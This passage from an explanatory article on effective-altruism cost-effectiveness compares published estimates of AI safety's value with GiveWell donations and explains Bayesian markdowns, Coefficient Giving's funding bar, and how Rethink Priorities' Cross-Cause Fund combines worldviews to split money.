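A figure that large requires humanity's descendants to settle space. Ten billion people living on Earth for a billion years would add up to 10¹⁹ years of life, and 10³² is ten trillion times as many. The future would have to contain even more life than that, because a million dollars can change the odds of survival only slightly. If it lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten million, the future would have to contain about 10³⁹ years of life on average.

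The donor in the walkthrough already counts the last period at a tenth of its full value. That factor would have to fall from 0.1 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ for GiveWell to match the AI fund's plain average. Ordinary doubts about the far future, such as thinking it half as valuable or a thousandth as likely, therefore don't change the ranking.

Duffy, a Rethink Priorities researcher who helped build the model, says it is largely based on the time-of-perils view, which simplifies the mathematics and reflects what many people in the field believe. Duffy acknowledges that the risk might instead stay flat, or rise and fall many times, and would like a future version to include these possibilities. If the risk stayed flat, the expected value of the far future would be lower, for the reasons Thorstad gives.

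Duffy recommends that skeptics give no value to anything that happens after 100 years. Five of the 14 moral and empirical outlooks behind the fund's own recommendations do this, and together they carry 30% of the total weight. Under these outlooks, the AI fund is compared with other options only by what it does for people in the next century.

Rethink Priorities has since changed the model, so new scores may not be comparable with those from March. The model now treats the chance that a benefit fades separately from the worry that nobody can tell whether a distant effect is good or bad. It also counts years of life saved separately from the years that people born later will live, so a donor can value preventing deaths without valuing the creation of more people. Rethink Priorities is less confident in how it divides money among AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk than in its other choices, because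 that division depends on "highly uncertain assumptions" about how dangerous each is.

### The estimates side by side

The last column converts each result to donations to GiveWell. It uses $5,000 per life for estimates in lives, and GiveWell's score for the two Rethink Priorities models. The microdooms row uses $6 million per career. The row for Hazem's career calculator uses an invented cost of $200,000 per year of work and covers catastrophe risks from 0.38% to 25%.

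| Estimate | Date | Unit | Who counts | Range | Value of $1 in GiveWell donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denkenberger and colleagues | 2022 | Cost per life saved | 9 billion people | $16 to $12,000 | $0.42 to $310 |
| Microdooms | 2023 | Microdooms per career | 8 billion people | 10 to 49 | $67 to $330 |
| Shulman and Thornley | Forthcoming | Chance of dying in a catastrophe within ten years | Americans alive today | About 1% | No estimate |
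| Hazem | 2026 | GiveWell donations per year of work | 90 billion people, mostly unborn | $2.6 million to $170 million | $13 to $850 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, early draft | Before 2021 | Lives saved per $10,000 | 10¹⁵ future people | 100,000 | $50,000 |
| Rethink Priorities, first model | 2023 | DALYs averted per $1,000 | People in the next 1,000 years | −56 to 154 | −$3 to $7 |
| Rethink Priorities, current model | March 2026 data | Weighted years of life per $1 million | Everyone, including the far future | −2.71 × 10³¹ to 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −$10²⁷ to $5 × 10²⁵ |

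These ranges measure different kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from random draws, while the others mostly show how the estimate changes when an assumption changes. The single figure from the early draft looks precise only because it has no range.

Published estimates differ mostly because they assume different numbers of future people. Under the draft's assumption about what $1 billion achieves, counting the people who could live in a settled Milky Way, rather than only those alive today, multiplies the value of a dollar by about 10²⁶. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary far less, since even 0.38% and 70% differ by a factor of less than 200.

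Among people alive today, the chance of a catastrophe and the size of the field matter much more. In the microdooms model with diminishing returns, one more career lowers the risk about 2,700 times as much as in Hazem's calculator. Three differences account for this:

- Each doubling of the field lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.0375 points (32 times)
- The newcomer joins 350 people, instead of adding 1.7 years of work to 15,000 (25 times)
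- All of the newcomer's work counts as additional, instead of 30% (3.3 times)

The first difference comes almost entirely from different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. If the risk is 25%, a fall of 1.2 percentage points reduces it by about 5%, the same share that Hazem assumes. The two models happen to agree on how much doubling research helps, the input with the least evidence behind it. Denkenberger and colleagues let this input vary by a factor of 100, which produces much of the range in their results.

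Whether the value is positive depends on how likely safety work is to do harm. The first three estimates of AI safety's benefits in the table don't include harm, so they can't be negative. Both of Rethink Priorities' models include it and give a negative value under some settings.

GiveWell's side of the comparison accounts for very little of the spread. The costs per life used in these comparisons range from $900 to $7,000, a factor of about eight. Duffy has conceded that Rethink Priorities may have overstated GiveWell's value by using the average of its 2025 grants, when an extra donation would probably fund grants closer to the funding bar. Halving GiveWell's score could change the result of a close comparison that counts only people alive today, but 10³⁰ would still be 10²⁶ times as large as 10,000.

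## Should weakly supported estimates be marked down before money is divided?

A donor who took the published estimates at face value would give everything to the project with the highest estimate, which is often the one with the least evidence. Holden Karnofsky argued against this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He wrote that a donor should adjust an estimate for how rough it is, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high.

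One of his examples compares two restaurants. The first has 3 reviews averaging 5 stars, and the second has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. The same method gives the restaurants these scores:

- First restaurant: (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or 3.97
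- Second restaurant: (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210, or 4.70

The imaginary reviews act as a prior. The choice of ten rather than one or a hundred doesn't come from the data, and Karnofsky recalled that the rankings changed dramatically when the site reduced the number.

Charity estimates don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of the error instead. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best guess is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance:

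Adjusted estimate = (prior ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an estimate with twice the error gets a quarter of the weight. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 is marked down to 5 when its standard error is 1, and to about 0.1 when its standard error is 10.

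Karnofsky applied this to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless given $10. However unlikely the threat is, a large enough number of victims seems to make paying worthwhile. But if the error is as large as the claim, the formula reduces a claim of X to X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 1 counts as 0.5, a claim of 10 as 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 as 0.001, so bigger threats deserve less attention.

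A fixed discount doesn't have this effect. Even if someone assumes a 99.99% chance that the stranger is lying, a ten-thousandth of a large enough number is still large. Karnofsky thought that multiplying an estimate by 1% or 10% was often far too small a correction.

In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust estimates toward a prior, and pointed out that doing so calculates expected value correctly and is no reason to stop maximizing it. Amodei thought expected value was fine as a goal, but that writing down every probability and payoff often misleads people because the numbers are too hard to work out.

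### Nets and AI safety in powers of ten

Estimates of cost-effectiveness can differ by factors of thousands, so the formula is easier to apply to their base-10 logarithms, where 1x becomes 0, 10x becomes 1 and 1,000x becomes 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the typical project is worth 1x. A net program has an estimate of 10x with an error of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. An AI safety project has an estimate of 1,000x with an error of 2, which corresponds to a factor of 100.

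The answer depends on how much projects really differ. If the prior has a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5, about two-thirds of projects are worth between 0.3x and 3x:

- Nets: 1 × 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74, or 5.4x
- AI safety: 3 × 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 4) = 0.18, or 1.5x

If the spread is 2, about two-thirds of projects are worth between 0.01x and 100x. An estimate of 1,000x is then less surprising, and the AI project keeps much more of it:

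- Nets: 1 × 4 ÷ (4 + 0.09) = 0.98, or 9.5x
- AI safety: 3 × 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 1.5, or 32x

These results are medians, so the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower. A donor who wants to do the most good on average needs the mean, which is higher because a project can turn out to be hundreds of times better than its median but can't be worth less than zero. (The estimates are powers of ten, which are always positive, so they exclude projects that do harm.) The mean equals the median multiplied by 10^(1.15 × the remaining variance).

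| Spread of the prior | Nets, median | AI safety, median | Nets, mean | AI safety, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.4x | 1.5x | 6.5x | 2.8x |
| 1 | 8.3x | 4.0x | 10x | 33x |
| 2 | 9.5x | 32x | 12x | 6,300x |

The AI project has the higher median if the spread is more than about 1.4, and the higher mean if it is more than about 0.76. Between those two values, the nets will probably do more good, but the AI project does more good on average.

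With a spread of 2, the AI project's mean is 200 times its median and higher than the original estimate of 1,000x, but the project has only about a 5% chance of doing as well as that mean. The top 2.5% of possible outcomes account for 90% of the mean. A rule that ignores those outcomes, as some of Rethink Priorities' settings nearly do, would therefore remove most of the project's value.

The high mean comes mostly from the prior. A typical project is worth 1x under every prior in the table, but with a spread of 2, the average project is worth about 40,000x, because a few are assumed to be astronomically good. An estimate of 1,000x is far below that average, so it lowers the mean to 6,300x. Choosing a wide prior because it seems modest therefore means making a very strong claim about the best projects.

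David Barry, another commenter on Karnofsky's post, showed how the spread might explain a real disagreement. GiveWell and Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate part of their income, disagreed about charities that treated schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Barry took a published estimate of about $100 per life saved and assumed that only the best 5% of these charities did as well. The cost for a typical charity then depends on how widely the middle 95% of them vary:

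- By a factor of 10: $260 per life saved
- By a factor of 100: $670
- By a factor of 1,000: $1,700
- By a factor of 10,000: $4,500

Barry guessed that Giving What We Can believed something like the first and GiveWell something like the last. A factor of 10,000 corresponds to a spread of 1 in the table above. At that spread, nets have the higher median, but AI safety has the higher mean. So even the prior Barry attributed to GiveWell would not settle the choice in favor of nets.

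### Objections to the markdown

Ord thought that a normal distribution in powers of ten was a useful approximation for global health programs, but that cases like Pascal's Mugging need a differently shaped prior. A normal distribution gives extreme values almost no probability, so even a very large estimate can do little to make them believable.

In an invented example with a different distribution of values, one project in 1,000 is worth 1,000x and the rest are worth 1x. A researcher rates every 1,000x project correctly, but also rates 5% of the 1x projects at 1,000x. A project rated at 1,000x then has about a 2% chance of being worth that much, and is worth about 21x on average. This is a markdown of 98%, but the project is still worth more than nets at 10x. If only one project in 10,000 is worth 1,000x, the average falls to about 3x, which is less than nets.

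People who work on catastrophic risks can argue that great projects are more common in their field than in global health, since preventing extinction would save billions of people. This is a reasonable argument for a wider prior, but not for having no prior. Karnofsky rejected the claim that a weak prior lets donors take rough estimates more or less literally. His reason was that everyone has some experience of how much their actions usually achieve. He also admitted that he couldn't say what the right prior for charities was. It might come from similar charities, from all charities or from everything people do to help others, and nobody has the data for any of these.

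Better evidence would make the prior less important. If four independent studies all put the AI project at 1,000x, each with an error of 2, their combined error would be 1, and the median under the narrow prior would rise from 1.5x to 4.0x. Sixteen such studies would raise it to 32x. The published models of AI safety are far from independent, since several of them rely on the same kind of guess about what doubling the field would achieve.

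A donor who gives nothing to AI safety because the estimates are too rough is acting as if its adjusted value were lower than that of nets, and the table shows how much that comparison depends on the prior. In its announcement of the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among very different causes, Rethink Priorities argues that people who don't use a model still have to weigh the same questions, but do so in their heads, where nobody can check their assumptions. It sees little reason to think the results are better.

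Karnofsky had considered this argument in 2011 and disagreed. He thought intuition could draw on far more information than he could put into a formula, and that a rough formula would lose more in accuracy than it gained in openness. He preferred to state his intuition plainly and let other people challenge it, though he conceded that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants to.

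A mistake in Rethink Priorities' FAQ supports the case for stating estimates as numbers. The FAQ says that when a funder allocates hundreds of millions of dollars, even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending a million dollars on modeling. But 0.001% of $200 million is only $2,000. Covering the cost would take a 0.5% improvement, which is plausible. Readers could not have found the error if the FAQ had only said that modeling is "well worth it".

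### Coefficient Giving's bar

Coefficient Giving funds both GiveWell's recommendations and much riskier projects, so it has to decide how much to trust each kind of estimate. According to *Cost-Effectiveness*, its unit of value is the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A dollar for someone who earns $500 a year counts as 100 units, and a year of healthy life as 100,000. Its bar for funding is around 2,000 units per dollar, or a year of healthy life for every $50.

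A grant can pass with a near-certain return of 3,000x or a 10% chance of 30,000x, since both have the same expected value. For example, one team wanted to develop a cheap scanner to detect lead in paint. Coefficient Giving guessed the chance that regulators would approve the scanner, use it and get lead out of paint, and concluded that the project would reduce the world's lead burden by 0.16% on average. That was worth 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000, a return of about 6,500x. Coefficient Giving made the grant, though it called the estimate uncertain.

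The 2,000x bar applies to Coefficient Giving's work on global health and wellbeing. This includes GiveWell's recommendations, funds for promoting economic growth and reducing lead exposure, and work on medical research and foreign aid policy. Using one bar lets Coefficient Giving shift money from a fund that is short of good projects to one that has more than it can pay for.

Coefficient Giving says that similar principles apply to its other work, including AI safety, but that its methods are most developed in global health. It deals with the deeper disagreements by dividing its resources among several worldviews, an approach it calls "worldview diversification". An AI safety grant therefore doesn't have to score higher than bednets on a shared scale, and the 2,000x bar doesn't show how Coefficient Giving would compare the two.

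Even within global health, the rougher estimates needed a markdown. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how researchers from the two organizations estimated the value of the same grants:

| Grants | Coefficient Giving's estimate compared with GiveWell's |
|---|---|
| GiveWell's, 2025 | 1.11 times as high |
| Coefficient Giving's, 2022 | 1.27 times as high |
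| Coefficient Giving's, 2025 | About 3 times as high |

GiveWell and Coefficient Giving nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, which mostly pay for well-tested programs. They disagreed much more about Coefficient Giving's grants, many of which pay for research or attempts to change policy. GiveWell's researchers might rate a grant at only about 1,000x when Coefficient Giving rated it at 3,000x. The gap shows how much more skeptical GiveWell is, but it doesn't show which side is right. The comparison is also imperfect because different people reviewed different grants in the two years.

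Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both sides and raised its correction, which it calls a "fudge factor", from 1.18x to 1.6x. It also found that health made up 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, not the 50% it had assumed. That mattered because it values health 25% more highly relative to income than GiveWell does. The larger correction and the higher health share together made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better. After these changes, Coefficient Giving treated 9x on GiveWell's scale as equal to 2,000x on its own.

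This helped persuade it to give GiveWell's recommendations $175 million for 2026, after promising in 2023 to give $300 million over three years. It also wanted to give slightly more than the estimates implied, because it suspected itself of favoring its own projects. Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, who wrote the post, disagreed about one further reason. Berger saw extra value in balancing risky grants with safer ones, while Reid thought the estimates already included that benefit.

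GiveWell (2026) announced that the commitment had grown to $1 billion by mid-2026, and in November it reached $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028. GiveWell's bar has fallen to 6x, or about 1,300x at the December 2025 conversion rate. If Coefficient Giving still wants the last dollar to do equal good in both places, its bar must also fall.

### How a 20% credence can take the whole budget

Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, puts bednets and AI safety in one model. The model scores each recipient under 14 worldviews, which are sets of assumptions about moral weights, risk and the future. Rethink Priorities gives each worldview a credence, or probability of being right. The worldviews often favor different recipients, so the model also needs a method for combining them.

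The choice of method can matter more than the credences. In an example from Rethink Priorities, a donor with $10 million gives 20% credence to a worldview that counts the far future and uses the average result of the simulations. The other 80% goes to a worldview that differs only in its distrust of the most favorable results. The donor would prefer Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund, under the first worldview and GiveWell under the second.

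One method lets each worldview spend its share of the money. GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. Another method, which philosophers call maximizing expected choiceworthiness, averages the scores and funds whatever comes out highest:

- Sentinel Bio: 20% × 1.12 × 10³¹ − 80% × 5.18 × 10²⁹ = 1.8 × 10³⁰
- GiveWell: 20% × 20,024 + 80% × 19,796 = about 19,800

Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million, although the donor is 80% confident in a worldview that considers it harmful.

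Rethink Priorities says the 80% credence "makes no practical difference" here, but a slightly higher credence would. If the donor's credence in the first worldview fell below about 4.4%, Sentinel Bio's average would turn negative and all the money would go to GiveWell. If the second worldview had scored Sentinel Bio at zero instead of negatively, a credence of around 2 × 10⁻²⁷ in the first would have been enough for Sentinel Bio to win.

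Under the same method, the AI safety fund gets no money in any of the walkthrough's six scenarios. Its score under the second worldview is so negative that the donor would need more than 96% credence in the first for the fund's average score to be positive. Even when the donor fully accepts the first worldview and has $100 million to spend, $60 million goes to the biosecurity fund and $40 million to a nuclear safety fund.

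Splitting the money by credence prevents one worldview from determining the whole allocation, but it doesn't account for how much is at stake under each. Two equally likely worldviews get equal shares, even if the choice between two funds makes almost no difference under one and an enormous difference under the other.

Rethink Priorities prefers bargaining methods, which model the worldviews as delegates negotiating in a parliament. Nash bargaining, the best-known version, picks the split that maximizes the product of the worldviews' gains, with each gain raised to the power of that worldview's credence. Suppose two worldviews have credences of 20% and 80%, and each one's top-scoring fund scores zero under the other. If the first worldview's fund gets a share x of the money, the product is x^0.2 × (1 − x)^0.8, which is highest when x is 20%. Multiplying all of one worldview's scores by a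 trillion wouldn't change the split, so a worldview gets no advantage from enormous scores.

The fund launched with nine methods, and Rethink Priorities now uses six. The final allocation is an average of the methods' recommendations, weighted by the credence given to each method. Rethink Priorities advises against giving any one method more than half the weight. Even within that limit, a small credence can have a large effect. If the donor in the example gave half the weight to each of the two methods, Sentinel Bio would get 60% of the money, three times the credence of the only worldview that favors it.

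### Where the fund's money goes

The fund supports eight other funds, including GiveWell's All Grants Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. It calculates its split by allocating a hypothetical $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a recipient's score as that recipient gets more money. Under the allocation set on May 18, 2026, animal welfare got 46%, including 13% for the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Later updates to the model may have changed these figures, but in November the FAQ still described animal welfare's share as relatively large.

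Animal welfare does well partly because some projects help many animals at low cost. Rethink Priorities also considers their effects easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. Preferring better-supported estimates, which favors GiveWell over AI safety in the example, therefore also favors work on hens, at least for worldviews that give animals much weight.

According to Webster in *Cross-Cause Fund*, the first round of about $700,000 followed the split in use at the time. If that was still the May allocation, about $320,000 went to animal welfare.

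Rethink Priorities says that many allocations close to the one it publishes are probably just as defensible, but that it has to publish a single one because donors can't work out from a range where to send their money.

### Critics of the judgment calls

One reader of Rethink Priorities' launch announcement doubted that 46% should go to animal welfare when AI might soon transform the world and make today's projects pointless. Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, replied that the model already cut the value of all work outside AI safety by 40%. He had chosen that figure after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies, and said it was not based on a rigorous model.

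Raising the cut to 90% would not send much more money to AI safety, Davis added, and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the cut also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work. Every alternative would lose five-sixths of its remaining value, which ought to help the AI fund, but Davis explained that the split also depends on attitudes to risk and on the methods for combining worldviews. Under a worldview in which the AI fund does harm, it gets no support however poor the alternatives are. Rethink Priorities has since replaced the single cut with a separate adjustment for each fund.

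Nick Laing, another commenter, worried about bias. He had asked Claude to rank the research team's interests, and the ranking leaned strongly toward animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Laing thought a more balanced team would be better because the model involved perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions. Davis objected that the list left out important contributors, including the project's leader, who had started out in global health. He agreed that no organization in the field was unbiased and asked critics to point to specific inputs they thought were wrong. Rethink Priorities also discloses that it has received grants from Longview Philanthropy, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Navigation Fund, which together account for five of the eight recipients.

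Vasco Grilo did question specific inputs, including the number of hens helped per dollar spent on cage-free campaigns. In a reply on the page about the first distribution, Laura Duffy explained how Rethink Priorities had calculated this number from two sources. One gave a best guess of 11 hens per dollar, with a range of 2 to 44. The other was a charity's own report of 2 hens per dollar. Duffy multiplied the charity's figure by 6 to 15, assuming that the campaigns also made companies act sooner, and then cut the result by 70% because future spending would probably achieve less. Giving both sources equal weight produced about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

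Duffy called the 70% a rough guess and said the range might be too narrow, because the two sources may not be independent. She also found a typo in the published range, which had ended at 22. The hen estimate is based partly on real data, but its adjustments are as subjective as GiveWell's. Rethink Priorities also adjusts estimates in the other direction, so that funds with cautious, self-critical estimates don't lose money to funds with optimistic ones. It acknowledges that this takes subjective judgment.

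Grilo's other main objection was that the model includes some uncertain effects but leaves out others. Campaigns for hens change how much feed farms need, and therefore how much land they use, which could affect huge numbers of ants and termites. Duffy said Rethink Priorities was too unsure whether these effects were good or bad to model them. Grilo replied that the model counts effects more than 500 years from now, which are also very uncertain. Laing would have left out both the effects on insects and those more than 500 years away.

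Duffy answered that researchers have methods for modeling extinction risk, and that most people in the field at least agree that preventing extinction is good. That agreement implies that a successful project would be good, but it doesn't show how large the benefit would be or whether the project will backfire. Duffy suggested that a future version of the model could shrink its estimates toward a prior, as Karnofsky proposed, with a different discount for each future year. But she didn't think the team had a good sense of how large the discount should be for the period after 500 years, even to the nearest power of ten.
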